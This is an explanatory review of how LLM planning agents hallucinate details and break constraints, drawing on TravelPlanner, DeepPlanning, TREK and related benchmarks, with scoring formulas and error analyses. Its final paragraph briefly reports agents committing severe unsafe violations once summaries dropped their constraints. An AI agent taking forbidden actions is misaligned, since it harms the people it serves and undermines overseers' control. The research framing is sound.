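# Hallucinated details and constraint violations in language-model planning agents, and how feedback and constraint checking reduce them

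## Planning tasks, types of constraint and how plans are scored

A planning agent is a program that uses a large language model to turn a request in ordinary language, such as one for a three-day beach trip under $1,400, into a detailed plan. Two kinds of error recur in these plans: hallucinated details, such as a restaurant or flight that does not exist, and violations of rules that the user either stated (a budget) or took for granted (the traveller has to get home). Researchers have studied both errors mostly in travel planning, because a trip must satisfy many interlocking rules and a program can check most of them against a database.

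### The agent and its tools

An agent's language model, called its base model, produces only text, and its information about flights and hotels comes from its training data. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) defines tools as external resources, such as databases or executable functions, that give an agent information beyond the model's internal knowledge. To use a tool, the model writes a line in a fixed format, such as the name of a flight search followed by two cities and a date. Ordinary software then runs the search and adds the result to the model's input.

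Many agents alternate tool calls with written reasoning, a pattern called ReAct, introduced by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). Each cycle consists of a thought, an action and an observation. At step *t*, the model's context contains all earlier actions and observations, and its next output is either a tool call or a string of ordinary language, which is called a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, where it can steer later steps. The context therefore grows with every cycle.

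Looking facts up reduces hallucination. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and labelled 200 of its attempts by hand. Half of the attempts used ReAct with a simple Wikipedia search tool, and half used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without tools. Hallucinated facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. However, faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought, and empty or useless search results accounted for another 23%. ReAct's overall accuracy was also slightly lower, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%.

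Researchers disagree about how much the interleaved thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on household tasks in a text game, GPT models did significantly better with chain-of-thought examples than with the original ReAct prompt, and that weaker or even irrelevant guidance in the thoughts did not hurt performance. These findings do not challenge the benefit of observations, the part of the loop that bears most directly on invented facts.

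### A trip as a constraint satisfaction problem

In artificial intelligence, a task in which many choices must fit together has long been called a constraint satisfaction problem. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a multi-agent travel planner, describes trip planning this way, as a triple ⟨*X*, *D*, *C*⟩ of variables, domains and constraints. One of the paper's examples illustrates all three parts with a traveller who wants to go from Washington to Myrtle Beach from 13 to 15 March 2022 for at most $1,400.

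The variables *X* are the blanks in the itinerary, such as transport on day 1, lunch on day 1 and lodging on day 2. Each variable has a domain, the set of values it may take. Here the searches returned two outbound flights, F3792603 and F3927581, and two return flights, F3791200 and F3926434, so the domain of each flight variable has two values. The domain of a lunch variable is the list of restaurants that the search returned for the city.

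Each constraint in *C* has a scope (the variables it concerns) and a relation (the combinations of values it allows). For the rule that no restaurant may appear twice, the scope is every meal of the trip, and the relation is every combination in which the restaurants all differ. A budget has a wider scope because it covers everything with a price. It is a global constraint, since the planner can judge it only on the whole itinerary. A requested room type is a local constraint, since the planner can check it on each lodging separately.

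An assignment *σ* is complete when it gives every variable a value from that variable's domain. It is feasible when, in addition, every constraint *c* holds:

$$\langle \sigma(x) \mid x \in \text{scope}(c) \rangle \in \text{rel}(c)$$

For the Myrtle Beach request, Choi and colleagues' system chose outbound flight F3927581, two nights at a listing called "Yellow submarine", six different restaurants and return flight F3791200. Its checker accepted the plan.

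An agent has to work out the domains and constraints itself, whereas a textbook problem of this kind states them. The agent's domains contain only what its searches returned, so a careless search can leave it with no feasible plan even though one exists. Some constraints are stated in the request. Others, such as a hotel's minimum stay, appear only in the search results, and some are never stated because any traveller would assume them.

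### TravelPlanner

Much of the evidence comes from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around a closed database, or sandbox. Six search tools give access to its 3,865,195 records. About 99% are flights, and the rest are driving distances, restaurants, attractions, lodgings and cities. The flights are real ones from March 2022, but each price is the distance multiplied by a random factor, and real restaurants and Airbnb listings are assigned to cities at random. A model's memory of actual restaurants is therefore of little use, and a restaurant that really is in Myrtle Beach counts as invented if the sandbox has no record of it there.

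The benchmark has 1,225 requests: 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Trips last 3 days for one city, 5 days for two and 7 days for three. Easy requests are for a single traveller and have one hard constraint, the budget. Medium requests have the budget and one other constraint, and hard requests have the budget and three others. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, and the builders then reset each budget based on the cost of that plan. Every request therefore has at least one feasible plan, though its cost may be close to the budget.

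Xie and colleagues score plans on eight commonsense and five hard constraints. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the test that the evaluation program applies for each constraint.

| Constraint | Type | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox | Commonsense | Every named item exists in the database; part of a name is enough, but the city must match exactly |
| Complete Information | Commonsense | Each day has its city, transport, meals, attraction and lodging; a dash marks a deliberate gap, an empty field fails |
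| Within Current City | Commonsense | Activities lie in that day's city, or in either city on a travel day |
| Reasonable City Route | Commonsense | The route connects to the home city at both ends and keeps to the destination state |
| Diverse Restaurants | Commonsense | No restaurant appears twice |
| Diverse Attractions | Commonsense | No attraction appears twice |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | Commonsense | No mixing of self-driving with flights or taxis |
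| Minimum Nights Stay | Commonsense | The stay is at least as long as the lodging requires |
| Budget | Hard | Total cost, at database prices, is within the limit |
| Room Rule | Hard | Every lodging meets the stated house rule, such as allowing pets |
| Room Type | Hard | Every lodging is of the requested type |
| Cuisine | Hard | Each requested cuisine appears in at least one meal |
| Transportation | Hard | No use of a means of travel that the user excluded |

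"Commonsense" is a loose label here. Many travellers eat twice at the same place or rent a car after a flight, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the list is based on their own consensus. The minimum stay is not really common sense either, because the agent has to read it in the lodging's record. Choi and colleagues class it with the explicit constraints for that reason.

The benchmark has two modes. In two-stage mode, the agent gathers information in at most 30 steps and saves it to a notebook, then plans using only the notebook. In sole-planning mode, the agent is given the destination cities and all the necessary records, and only has to write the plan. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original tests, produced fully valid plans for 0.6% of test requests in two-stage mode and 4.4% in sole-planning mode, which gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty lies in the search.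 In both modes, a language model converts the written plan into structured fields before the evaluation program checks it, so a few errors may come from the conversion.

### What counts as a hallucinated detail

A hallucinated detail is an item in a plan that is absent from, or contradicts, the information available to the agent. Expressing the task as a constraint satisfaction problem helps distinguish hallucinated details from omissions and broken rules. An invented restaurant is a value from outside the variable's domain. An omission is a variable with no value, such as a night without lodging. A broken rule combines only real items, but in a way that a constraint forbids, such as using the same restaurant for two dinners.

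Errors about real items, such as a wrong departure time for an actual flight, are harder to classify. They contradict the available information and so meet the definition, but the agent had the right record and misreported it rather than inventing something. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that used one flight number for both the outward and return journeys. The number was real, but no return flight had it, and they count the error as a hallucination. Misquoted prices do not affect the score, because the structured plan has no field for them and the budget test looks up prices itself.

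TravelPlanner counts hallucination as a violation of "Within Sandbox", one of its commonsense constraints. The commonsense score therefore combines invented facts with other errors, such as repeated restaurants and odd routes, so assessing hallucination requires the figures for "Within Sandbox" alone. When a search finds no flight on the chosen date, agents tend to either invent one or leave the field blank, so the same problem can violate "Within Sandbox" in one plan and "Complete Information" in another.

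### Pass rates

Let *P* be the set of plans under test and *C<sub>p</sub>* the constraints of one type, commonsense or hard, that apply to plan *p*. The micro pass rate is the share of single constraints that the plans satisfy:

$$\text{Micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ satisfies } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint of that type:

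$$\text{Macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ satisfies every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

The final pass rate is stricter again and counts a plan only if it satisfies all its commonsense and all its hard constraints:

$$\text{Final} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ satisfies every commonsense and hard constraint}]}{|P|}$$

The overall success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two macro rates. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) still uses the rule that an attempt succeeds only if it fully satisfies both types of constraint.

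Papers use different denominators to calculate pass rates. Xie and colleagues divide by all tested plans, so a request that yields no plan counts as a failure, while Choi and colleagues calculate the macro and final rates over delivered plans only. If an agent delivers plans for 80 of 100 requests and 40 of those plans are valid, its final pass rate is 40% by the first definition and 50% by the second. The two rates converge as the delivery rate, the share of requests that receive any plan, approaches 100%.

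High micro scores go with low final scores because every constraint is one more chance to fail. Suppose that a plan faces 13 constraints and meets each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it meets them all is

$$0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$$

so an agent with a micro score of 95% would produce a fully valid plan only about half the time. To reach 90% it would have to meet each constraint about 99.2% of the time. No TravelPlanner request in fact carries all 13. An easy one has nine and a hard one twelve, for which the same sum gives 63% and 54%.

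Treating failures as independent is a simplification, because one failed hotel search can leave a night without lodging and make a plan fail several tests at once. If every failing plan failed all 13 tests, 95% of plans would be fully valid. If no plan failed more than one test, 13 × 5% = 65% of plans would fail and 35% would be fully valid. The micro score alone is not enough to place an agent within that range.

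The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Nimasha and colleagues added a step that repaired over-budget plans, the plans broke more individual commonsense rules (the commonsense micro rate fell from 88.9% to 81.1%), but more of them met every constraint (the final pass rate rose from 25% to 35%). A second comparison in the same paper puts the final pass rate without repair at 20%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

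### The automatic hard-constraint failure

Bui and colleagues explain that a TravelPlanner plan that fails "Complete Information" or "Within Sandbox" automatically fails the hard-constraint test too, even if it meets the budget and room-type requirements. This rule affects how to read nearly every TravelPlanner result. Choi and colleagues put such plans in a separate category, "Eval unqualified", because checking hard constraints means little when details are missing or hallucinated. Their reasoning makes sense, since the evaluation program cannot add up the cost of a trip that includes a restaurant with no price.

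The Myrtle Beach plan shows the effect. It comes from an easy request, so it must meet eight commonsense constraints and one hard constraint, the budget. We treat the original plan as fully valid, as its checker judged it, and then make one change to the dinners at a time.

| Version of the plan | Commonsense constraints met | Hard-constraint test | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | Pass | Pass |
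| First dinner at an invented "Harbor Lantern Grill" | 7 of 8 | Automatic fail | Fail |
| First dinner field left empty | 7 of 8 | Automatic fail | Fail |
| Both dinners at the same real, affordable restaurant | 7 of 8 | Pass | Fail |

Each change breaks one commonsense constraint and makes the plan fail. With the invented restaurant, the plan also loses its budget score, even though nothing suggests that the traveller would overspend. The repeated restaurant does not affect the budget score.

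Over a whole test set the rule can make an agent look better at following instructions when it has only stopped inventing things. Imagine 100 plans for easy requests, all of them affordable and complete, of which 40 contain an invented item. The hard-constraint macro rate is 60%. If a new module cuts the number with invented items to 10, the rate rises to 90%, though no plan has become any cheaper. In general,

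$$\text{Hard macro} = \Pr(\text{no missing or invented items}) \times \Pr(\text{all hard constraints met} \mid \text{no missing or invented items})$$

and a study that gives only the product leaves open which factor moved.

Some newer benchmarks separate the scores further. *Trip+* (2026), a test of personalised travel planning, reports separate averages for how complete a plan is, how well it agrees with the sandbox and how workable it is in practice. It also reports the share of hard constraints met. These partial scores make it easier to see what an agent got wrong, but they also give some credit to a plan that nobody could follow.

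## Benchmark results: which facts agents invent and which constraints they break

TravelPlanner's first results date from 2024, and base models and agent designs have improved a great deal since. The results are still useful because Xie and colleagues published a pass rate for every constraint and tested GPT-4-Turbo both with and without having to search for information. 0.6% of its plans were fully valid when it had to search, compared with 4.4% when it didn't. Their baseline program, which only minimised cost, never produced a fully valid plan, but it met 52.4% of individual hard constraints, compared with 44.3% for GPT-4-Turbo without searching.

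### TravelPlanner, constraint by constraint

The figures below are the rounded percentages of GPT-4-Turbo's plans that met each constraint. Ranges give the lowest and highest results across easy, medium and hard requests. Only hard requests include the last constraint, on means of transport.

| Constraint | Agent searches for itself | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox | 31–37% | 72–79% |
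| Complete Information | 53–58% | 95–96% |
| Within Current City | 67–69% | 81–89% |
| Reasonable City Route | 45–55% | 99–100% |
| Diverse Restaurants | 81–87% | 88–91% |
| Diverse Attractions | 90–94% | 100% |
| Non-conflicting Transportation | 70–83% | 57–88% |
| Minimum Nights Stay | 46–51% | 29–37% |
| Budget | 4–10% | 25–37% |
| Room Rule | 6–11% | 32–44% |
| Cuisine | 11% | 47–58% |
| Room Type | 12–14% | 46–57% |
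| Transportation | 19% | 78% |

When agents were given the information, the share of plans with no invented items rose from 31–37% to 72–79%, and almost every plan was complete and followed a sensible route.

Pass rates on the hard constraints also rose, partly because fewer plans failed them automatically. On easy requests, at most 37.4% of the searching agent's plans were eligible to pass the budget test, because the others failed "Within Sandbox". The 10.1% that passed were at least 27% of the eligible plans. With the information supplied, 37.4% of all plans passed the budget test, which was between 49% and 53% of the eligible plans. These pass rates are consistent with the searching agent being worse at keeping to a budget, or being just as good but failing more often because it invented restaurants.

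Compliance with the minimum stay fell instead, from 46–51% to 29–37%. A likely reason is that the agent now had real lodgings to choose from, with minimum stays it could break, whereas an invented lodging has no record in the database and so no minimum stay. Similarly, a plan with no transport on some days has less that can conflict, which may explain why easy and medium plans mixed incompatible means of transport more often when the information was complete. Xie and colleagues also note that the minimum stay and the budget both require the agent to consider later days while it fills in earlier ones, which a model that writes its plan from start to finish does badly.

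### Two routes to a hallucinated detail

Missing information is one reason agents invent items. Xie and colleagues compared the search results saved in the agent's notebook with the searches the reference plans needed. For a 7-day trip, the agent saved on average 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 distance searches, while the reference had four of each. For restaurants, attractions and lodging, it saved about 2.4 of the three searches needed per category. Such a trip visits three cities and so has four legs, which means the agent typically had no transport data for at least half of them. It then either made something up or left the field empty. The agent may have run some of the missing searches without saving the results, but it planned from the notebook alone, so it still lacked that data when planning.

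For all five kinds of search combined, the agent saved 3.7 of 7 results for a 3-day trip, 6.6 of 12 for a 5-day trip and 9.3 of 17 for a 7-day trip. The proportion hardly changes, but the number of gaps the agent must fill or leave open rises from about three to nearly eight.

Agents also mix up facts they already have. The plan that used one flight number for both directions came from the mode in which the agent receives all the necessary records, so its input included the correct return flight. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of details in a large amount of text.

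Comparing the two modes roughly shows how large each problem is. On hard requests, 66% of plans failed "Within Sandbox" when the agent searched and 21% failed when it did not. Missing searches cannot explain the 21%. They probably explain much of the 45-point difference, but not all of it, because the searching agent also had to choose the cities, and about 7% of its runs delivered no plan, which counts as a failure.

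In some of those runs, the agent searched for flights on dates outside 2022, the year the sandbox covers, received an empty result and tried the same dates again. Three failed attempts in a row ended the run. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool-use errors and repetitive loops another 6.0%. In another case, an agent wrote that it needed to keep costs down and then picked items seemingly at random, including expensive ones. Every item in that plan could be real, so counting hallucinations would not reveal the error.

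### DeepPlanning: trips by the minute and shopping carts

In TravelPlanner, agents list places for each day, without times. In *DEEPPLANNING*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a schedule that accounts for every minute of the day, with the cost of each item and a budget summary. Their benchmark, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, has 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and 120 shopping tasks in English. Each task has its own closed database, with an average of 7,708 records from Chinese travel and map services for travel tasks and 171 records of synthetic products for shopping tasks. Agents have nine tools for travel tasks and 15 for shopping tasks.

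Zhang and colleagues built each task backwards from its solution. They started with a basic outline, such as two cities and a date, and added personal requirements, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00. Then they added obstacles that an agent can discover only by using its tools. A major attraction might be closed on the planned day, or a flight might have too few seats left. In shopping tasks, a coupon might make a set of products with higher list prices cheaper overall. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained, had a language model turn the requirements into a conversational request, and asked human experts to check the result.

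A language model converts the written itinerary into structured fields, and program code then scores the itinerary on 21 commonsense checkpoints in eight groups.

| Group | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Route consistency | Correct number of days; route ends where it began; connected travel between cities |
| Sandbox compliance | Lodging, attractions, meals and transport all exist in the database |
| Itinerary structure | Traceable lodging; days end at the lodging; enough meals; enough attractions |
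| Time feasibility | No overlaps; reasonable transfer times |
| Business hours | Attractions open; restaurants serving; no visits on closing days |
| Duration | Reasonable length for visits; reasonable length for meals |
| Cost calculation | Correct totals |
| Diversity | Varied meals; varied attractions |

A plan earns one eighth of the commonsense score for each group of checkpoints it passes in full, and nothing for a group if it fails any checkpoint in it. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets every requirement in the request and 0 otherwise. A plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect. For shopping, the code calculates the share of the correct products that are in the agent's cart. A cart counts as fully correct only if it matches the correct cart exactly.

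### Errors in 140 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues annotated the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on, 80 from travel tasks and 60 from shopping tasks. They sorted the errors into three classes, two of which have subtypes.

| Class | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Insufficient search | The agent never looks up the travel time between two places |
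| | Tool misuse | The agent enters coordinates with the wrong precision |
| | Fact displacement | The agent retrieves a price of 100 yuan and writes 150 in the plan |
| Local reasoning | Explicit constraint | The user asks for a three-star hotel and the agent ignores it |
| | Implicit constraint | The agent books a flight for four people when two tickets remain |
| Global optimisation | | Activities overlap, or the agent misses the cheapest mix of products and coupons |

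Hallucinated details again have two causes, insufficient search and fact displacement. Insufficient search most often leaves gaps in journeys within a city, because the agent must find the coordinates of both places before it can request a route between them. Agents were more likely to skip these steps as the number of attractions grew. In fact displacement, the agent retrieves a detail correctly and then misstates it or replaces it with an invented value. TravelPlanner does not check quoted prices, so it would not detect the 150-yuan error.

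Global failures were the largest class, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The annotators also recorded 86 implicit-constraint failures in travel and 21 in shopping. Both travel counts exceed the number of travel runs because one run can contain several errors of the same kind. For example, an agent that plans a visit to a closed museum on Monday and books seats on a full train on Tuesday has broken two implicit constraints. The 101 global failures therefore average about 1.3 per failed travel run and cannot be read as a percentage of runs. Shopping had 52 global failures across 60 runs, so at least eight runs had none.

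The number of global failures also depends on how broadly Zhang and colleagues defined the class. It includes overlapping activities, breaks between one day and the next, repeated types of restaurant and poor use of coupons, which a finer scheme would have separated. One error can also cause another. If an agent never looks up a 50-minute drive, two later activities may overlap, which is a global failure caused by a missing search. A high number of global failures therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent's main weakness is weighing up the whole plan. The sample also comes from a single model and includes only its failures.

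The shopping counts are uncertain for another reason. In March 2026 the benchmark's website, Qwen's *DeepPlanning*, announced that its developers had changed several shopping tasks and corrected wrong answers in others. Some scores then changed substantially. DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning rose from 10.6% fully correct carts to 38.0%, while GPT-5 fell from 44.2% to 42.1%. Some of the 60 shopping failures may therefore have been correct carts that were graded against wrong answers. The travel scores did not change.

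### The gap between good scores and correct plans

The best model in the original DeepPlanning tests, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, had a commonsense score of 88.5 and met every personal requirement in 83.3% of its travel plans, but only 35.0% of the plans were fully correct. A fully correct plan must also meet every personal requirement, so 48.3% of the plans did everything the user had asked and still failed on common sense. Users would have trouble spotting these errors because they involve things the users never mentioned, such as a museum's closing day. In shopping, GPT-5.2's carts contained 84.8% of the right products on average, but only 54.2% of the carts were fully correct.

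A model can have higher average scores but fewer fully correct plans. On Qwen's March 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scores slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on common sense (86.1) and personal requirements (80.3), but more of its plans are fully correct (61.5%). Its errors are concentrated in fewer plans. Dividing the lost commonsense points among the failed plans gives an average of about 2.9 failed groups out of eight for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 1.4 for GPT-5.2. Runs that ended without a usable plan could explain the higher figure, since they would fail all eight groups at once.

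A checker that fixes one error per plan would therefore correct many of GPT-5.2's failed plans but fewer of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Scores also fall as trips get longer. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on trips of two to seven days, and each model's average of the commonsense and personalised scores declined with length. For shopping, the share of correct carts fell as tasks added price ranges and then coupons, both of which link one product to another. In *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o received all the necessary information in advance and produced fully valid plans for 3.5% of requests for 3-day trips, 1.7% for 5-day trips and none for 7-day trips.

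Part of this fall occurs because every day of a trip must be right, just as final pass rates are lower than micro scores because a plan must meet every constraint. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each day right, it would complete 81% of 2-day trips without error but only 48% of 7-day trips, even though it planned the last day as well as the first. A decline in whole-trip scores is therefore weak evidence that the agent makes more errors per day as the plan grows. In TravelPlanner and TripCraft, longer trips also visit more cities.

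### Unstated needs and impossible requests

Every request in TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning has a solution, so neither benchmark tests whether an agent will report that a request is impossible or fabricate a plan for it. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 267 impossible requests among its 800 travel tasks. The user might name a hotel that does not exist, require a direct flight on a route that has none, or set a budget below the lowest possible cost. The agent had to refuse and give the correct reason. GPT-5.6, the strongest of the 15 models tested, did so in 97.0% of cases, and the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 23.2%.

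Real requests can also be impossible because a tool or some context is missing or the user's aim is unclear. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 100 such queries that three models had all judged unsolvable, taken from the logs of Amap, a Chinese map service. GPT-5.1 recognised 80% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 51% and GPT-4.1 35%. These scores depend only on whether the agent's first response contained a fixed marker, so an agent that omitted it did not necessarily invent anything. In TREK, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused correctly 91.0% of the time. TREK's instructions list the only three valid reasons for refusing and explain how to check whether a named place exists, which probably makes the task much easier.

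TREK also tests unstated needs that follow from the kind of traveller. Someone travelling with pets, for example, needs a hotel that accepts them. GPT-5.6 failed to meet these needs in full on 53.7% of the tasks that had any, while its failure rate on every other test was 13.3% or lower. It produced fully correct plans for 46.2% of the solvable tasks, compared with 6.6% for the median model.

Invented items were a smaller problem. They appeared in 5.1% of GPT-5.6's tasks and 18.4% of the median model's, although this test checks names, flight numbers and timetables but not prices. Qi and colleagues describe a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki for which Amazon's Nova-Pro booked hotels from the database and then added visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower, famous landmarks that the database does not contain. The model added them from memory, even though its instructions were to use only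 what the tools returned. A real traveller could visit Hagia Sophia, but the agent has not looked up the opening hours or the ticket price and may get them wrong.

An agent can avoid inventing items and still write plans that nobody could follow. DeepSeek-V3.2 avoided invented items on 94.6% of tasks, nearly as often as GPT-5.6, but it left too little time to travel between places on 85.4% of the tasks where the test applied. Qwen3-Next-80B used the travel-time tool on 95.6% of tasks, more than any other model, but still left too little travel time on 93.8%.

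In TripCraft, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that agents often misjudged pace, planning too little for adventurous travellers and too much moving about for those who wanted to relax. This fault is hard to count as an error because every item in such a plan may be real and the plan may break no rules.

### How the tests shape the counts

Many of these errors depend on rules that reasonable people could dispute. DeepPlanning requires at least two hours between lunch and dinner, while TripCraft requires four hours between meals, so a three-hour gap would break only TripCraft's rule. DeepPlanning also requires every meal to last between one and two hours, so a plan with a quick lunch counts as faulty even if the traveller prefers one. TREK scores unstated needs against a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, which the agent never sees. For luxury travellers, the list includes a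 five-star hotel with an amenity such as a spa, a gym or a bar. Some of GPT-5.6's failures may be reasonable choices that don't match the list.

The word "commonsense" also covers different abilities. TravelPlanner uses these constraints to test whether an agent applies rules it hasn't been told. DeepPlanning states most of the rules in the agent's instructions, including those on opening hours, meals and repeated restaurants. Both benchmarks record a repeated restaurant as a lack of variety, but the agent has failed to infer a rule in TravelPlanner and failed to follow a stated one in DeepPlanning. Checking seat availability requires another ability, since the agent has to notice a number in its search results and connect it with the size of the group.

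Synthetic requests also affect the rates. Xie and colleagues tied each budget to the cost of a known valid plan, DeepPlanning allows only one best solution, and about half the solvable tasks in TREK have tight budgets. Many real travellers have more money to spare or would accept any of several hotels, so agents might exceed their budgets less often. But real requests are vaguer and leave out details that synthetic ones always supply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their requests may differ from those of real users. The percentages are best read as results under deliberately difficult conditions, not as estimates of how often an ordinary traveller would receive a bad plan.

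Within these limits, error counts can show where an agent fails, such as the transport searches that TravelPlanner's agent didn't make or the opening hours and seat numbers that Claude Opus 4.5 overlooked. They are much less useful for finding the cause. When an agent repeats the outward flight number for the return trip, the return flight may have been buried in a long input, the model may have copied the number it had just written, or the program that converts the plan into structured fields may have made the mistake. All three would be scored as the same error. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one feature of the input at a time and see whether the errors change.

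## Input-manipulation experiments: why agents lose track of facts and constraints

Researchers have altered planning agents' inputs by blanking out prices, shortening the reference text, repeating the constraints, making requests impossible and making tasks urgent. Few of these experiments change only one thing, so they separate some causes better than others.

### Blanking out prices and constraints

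Jian Xie, the first author of TravelPlanner, also led a study of how strongly each part of the input affects a plan, *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The method takes a plan that a model has written, blanks out one part of the input and measures how far the probability of each piece of the plan falls. The attribution score of input part *x<sub>i</sub>* for the *j*-th piece of the plan, *y<sub>j</sub>*, is

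$$S_{i,j} = P(y_j \mid X, Y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_j \mid \hat{X}_i, Y_{1:j-1})$$

Here *X* is the full input, *X̂<sub>i</sub>* is the input without *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *Y*<sub>1:*j*−1</sub> is the plan up to that point. Suppose a model picks a lodging with probability 0.60 when the input includes the price and 0.58 when the price is blank. The score is 0.02, so the price hardly affected the choice. If the probability had fallen to 0.10, the score would have been 0.50.

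Xie and colleagues applied the method to TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode by blanking out attributes of the items the agent had chosen. They also blanked out the rule descriptions in BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which an agent rearranges blocks under fixed rules, such as not picking up a block when its hand is full. They rescaled the scores so that 100 would mean one part of the input dominated the plan, and every constraint scored below 25. In TravelPlanner, cuisine was the only attribute that noticeably affected Llama 3.1-70B's choices.

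The researchers then blanked out the request. The request's score fell with each additional step in BlocksWorld and each additional day in TravelPlanner, and success rates fell too.

The experiments also tested whether lessons from earlier failures would help. In two conditions, agents attempted the training tasks and wrote general lessons from their failed plans. Agents in the behavioural-cloning condition saw each failed plan with a correct one, while those in the oracle-feedback condition saw an explanation of the failure from a solver or the evaluation program. In a third condition, people wrote the lessons. In BlocksWorld, both model-written and human-written lessons improved performance, even though they mostly restated rules already in the prompt.

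On TravelPlanner, adding lessons to the prompt raised the final pass rate by an average of 2.2 percentage points across four models. Llama 3.1-70B's rate rose from 2.2% to 6.1%, while GPT-4o's rose from 7.8% to 8.3%, a difference of one plan in 180. The lessons affected the plans as a whole, but a lesson about lodging had little specific effect on the choice of lodging.

Training GPT-4o on the 45 example plans raised its final pass rate much further, to 25.0%. The share of its plans that met every commonsense constraint rose from 31.1% to 68.9%, while the share that met every hard constraint rose only from 31.1% to 39.4%. A likely reason is that the commonsense rules are the same for every trip, so a model can learn them from examples, whereas budgets and room types change with each request.

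### What a low attribution score means

A model can rely on a constraint even when the constraint has a low score. When Xie and colleagues removed the rules from the BlocksWorld prompts, Llama 3.1-70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%. This may be because the rules determine a few critical steps and leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

A model can also comply with rules that have a low attribution score. After training on correct BlocksWorld plans, Llama 3.1-8B solved 48.4% of the puzzles with the rules in its prompt and 45.8% without them, compared with 0.6% before training. The rules' attribution score was small, apparently because the model had learned them and no longer needed them in the prompt.

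The declining influence of the request also has more than one possible explanation. The model may lose track of the request as the plan grows, or the request may matter less because the plan now repeats much of it. When researchers blank out the request to score day 5, the input still contains the first four days of the plan, which already show the home city, the destination and the kind of lodging. The blanks themselves may also affect the model's output, because a prompt with a blank in place of a price is unusual text.

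These scores are best read as results for older models. They come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 models, released in 2024, because OpenAI's interface did not give researchers enough access to score GPT models. When prompted directly, no model in the study passed more than 20% of TravelPlanner requests, including OpenAI's o1, which passed 15.6%.

### Long inputs and forgotten constraints

In *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents mix up details because their input is too long. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, on TravelPlanner, where the reference text averaged 10,000 tokens (word fragments). They shortened the text by about 60% by removing columns that a planner does not need, such as phone numbers, and options that broke a stated constraint, such as restaurants with the wrong cuisine. The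 share of plans with an invented item fell from 57.4% to 41.6% on the validation requests and from 61.1% to 49.8% on the test requests.

However, the shorter text also made the task easier, since a planner cannot choose a restaurant with the wrong cuisine if none is listed. This probably explains part of why the share of individual hard constraints met rose from 11.0% to 29.0% on the validation requests. It less obviously explains why the model invented fewer items.

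Chen and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. With the shortened text, increasing the number of examples from one to five raised the hallucination rate from 35.5% to 49.8%. The extra examples did not change the options for the trip, so this result is more direct evidence that prompt length affects hallucination. But each example names places from another trip, and the model may have copied some of them.

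Agents may also forget constraints during a long exchange. In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 307 household tasks in which the agent learns of a hidden constraint only after proposing a plan that breaks it. For example, an agent that suggests ironing a suit may learn there is no iron. Agents sometimes broke constraints they had already been told about, so the researchers repeated every disclosed constraint at each turn.

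The reminders typically raised the share of tasks whose final plan met every constraint by 5 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy, which also requires the plan to be safe, physically plausible and effective, rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. Forgetting therefore explains some of the violations, but finding a plan that works within the constraints is a separate difficulty. Without the reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints on 91.2% of tasks, but its accuracy was 34.5%.

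Sometimes the constraints are no longer in the input. Software that runs agents for long periods often replaces old messages with a summary. The summary can preserve the agent's progress but leave out what the agent must not do. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that weakened constraints combined with an opportunity to act unsafely were enough to cause severe violations, and that restoring the original constraints eliminated these violations. Reminders probably worked better here than in AdaPlanBench because they restored missing information and because declining a forbidden action is easier than devising a new plan.

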